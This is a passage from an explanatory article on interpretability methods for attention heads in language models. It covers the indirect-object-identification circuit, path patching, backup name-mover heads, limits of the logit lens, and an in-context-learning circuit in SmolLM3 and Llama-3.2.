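The circuit does better than the full model on the longer prompts because isolating it removed the information that "Mary" had been repeated. The researchers isolated it by replacing everything outside it with averages. The S-inhibition heads, which receive information about both repeated names in the full model, then received information only about the repetition of "John", so they steered the name-movers towards the right answer.

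Nainani and colleagues used path patching on the longer prompts and found circuits with the same 26 heads and some extra connections. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads help the model answer correctly, as before. At the second "Mary", the same heads make the right answer less likely, because they cause the S-inhibition heads to steer the name-movers away from "Mary". Heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6 respond about equally to both repeated names. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still respond much more strongly to "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

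These heads still have the same general function, which is to detect a repeated name and steer other heads away from it, but whether this helps depends on which name is repeated. Ablating a head's output at both names could therefore show little effect even if the head matters a great deal at each one. Researchers can detect this by using path patching separately for each name and reporting results separately for each form of prompt.

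Previous-token head 2.2 also attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first. A score averaged over random tokens would not show this preference.

### When the answer is already there

A late head may attend to the right answer because the model already predicts it. For example, McDougall and colleagues replaced what head 10.7 takes from most earlier tokens with averages, leaving only the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. The head kept 95.2% of its effect. On IOI, it attends to "Mary" largely because the name-movers have already raised that name's logit. Xu suggested that Pythia 1B's name-mover candidates also read an answer that was already present, though removing them together with the S-inhibition candidates lowered performance further.

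A head that can do the job may also stay inactive because an earlier head has already done it. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name-movers the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. This drastic intervention was equivalent to zeroing every component between the two groups of heads. But they also report that backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, with nothing removed. They suggest that several heads can do the job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that makes the later ones less active.

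Researchers can check whether the answer is already present by converting the residual stream into logits just before the candidate head acts, a technique called the logit lens. If "Mary" already has a much higher logit than "John", the head is probably not the original source of the answer, though its direct contribution may show that it strengthens that answer. A more direct test is to remove the earlier heads that write the name and see whether the candidate still attends to the name.

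The logit lens can miss information that later heads use. McDougall and colleagues edited the name-movers' signal to the backup heads, removing the part that points directly towards the logit of "Mary". The contributions of most backup heads barely changed, so these heads must respond mainly to some other part of the signal. So when the logit lens doesn't show the answer, that doesn't prove the candidate head supplies it.

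### Heads that matter without the expected pattern

Attention scores can also miss heads that matter, such as the heads in GPT-2 medium that drive the IOI answer without attending to the names. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides evidence from two larger models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which label a sentence after seeing labelled examples. The researchers began with 95 heads in SmolLM3 and 94 in Llama, chosen largely by direct contribution. They then screened 352 heads in SmolLM3 and 288 in Llama one at a time, and found 12 and 17 more with clear effects. With these heads added, the circuit reproduced the behaviour on its own in both models.

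Eleven of the 12 additional heads in SmolLM3 have recognisable attention patterns. Four give 29% to 44% of their attention to the labels in the examples, and seven give 34% to 74% to the sentence the model must label. An attention score for those positions might have found them, so they are better evidence of the limits of direct contribution than of the limits of attention scores. The twelfth, head 22.4, is an attention sink, and its attention alone would give a researcher little reason to choose it over any other sink.

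The researchers had also predicted that early heads that matter for rare labels would attend to the labels in the examples. But they note that the attention patterns of four such heads show them doing very little. Screening every head by ablation can find heads like these, as long as no other head compensates when they are removed.
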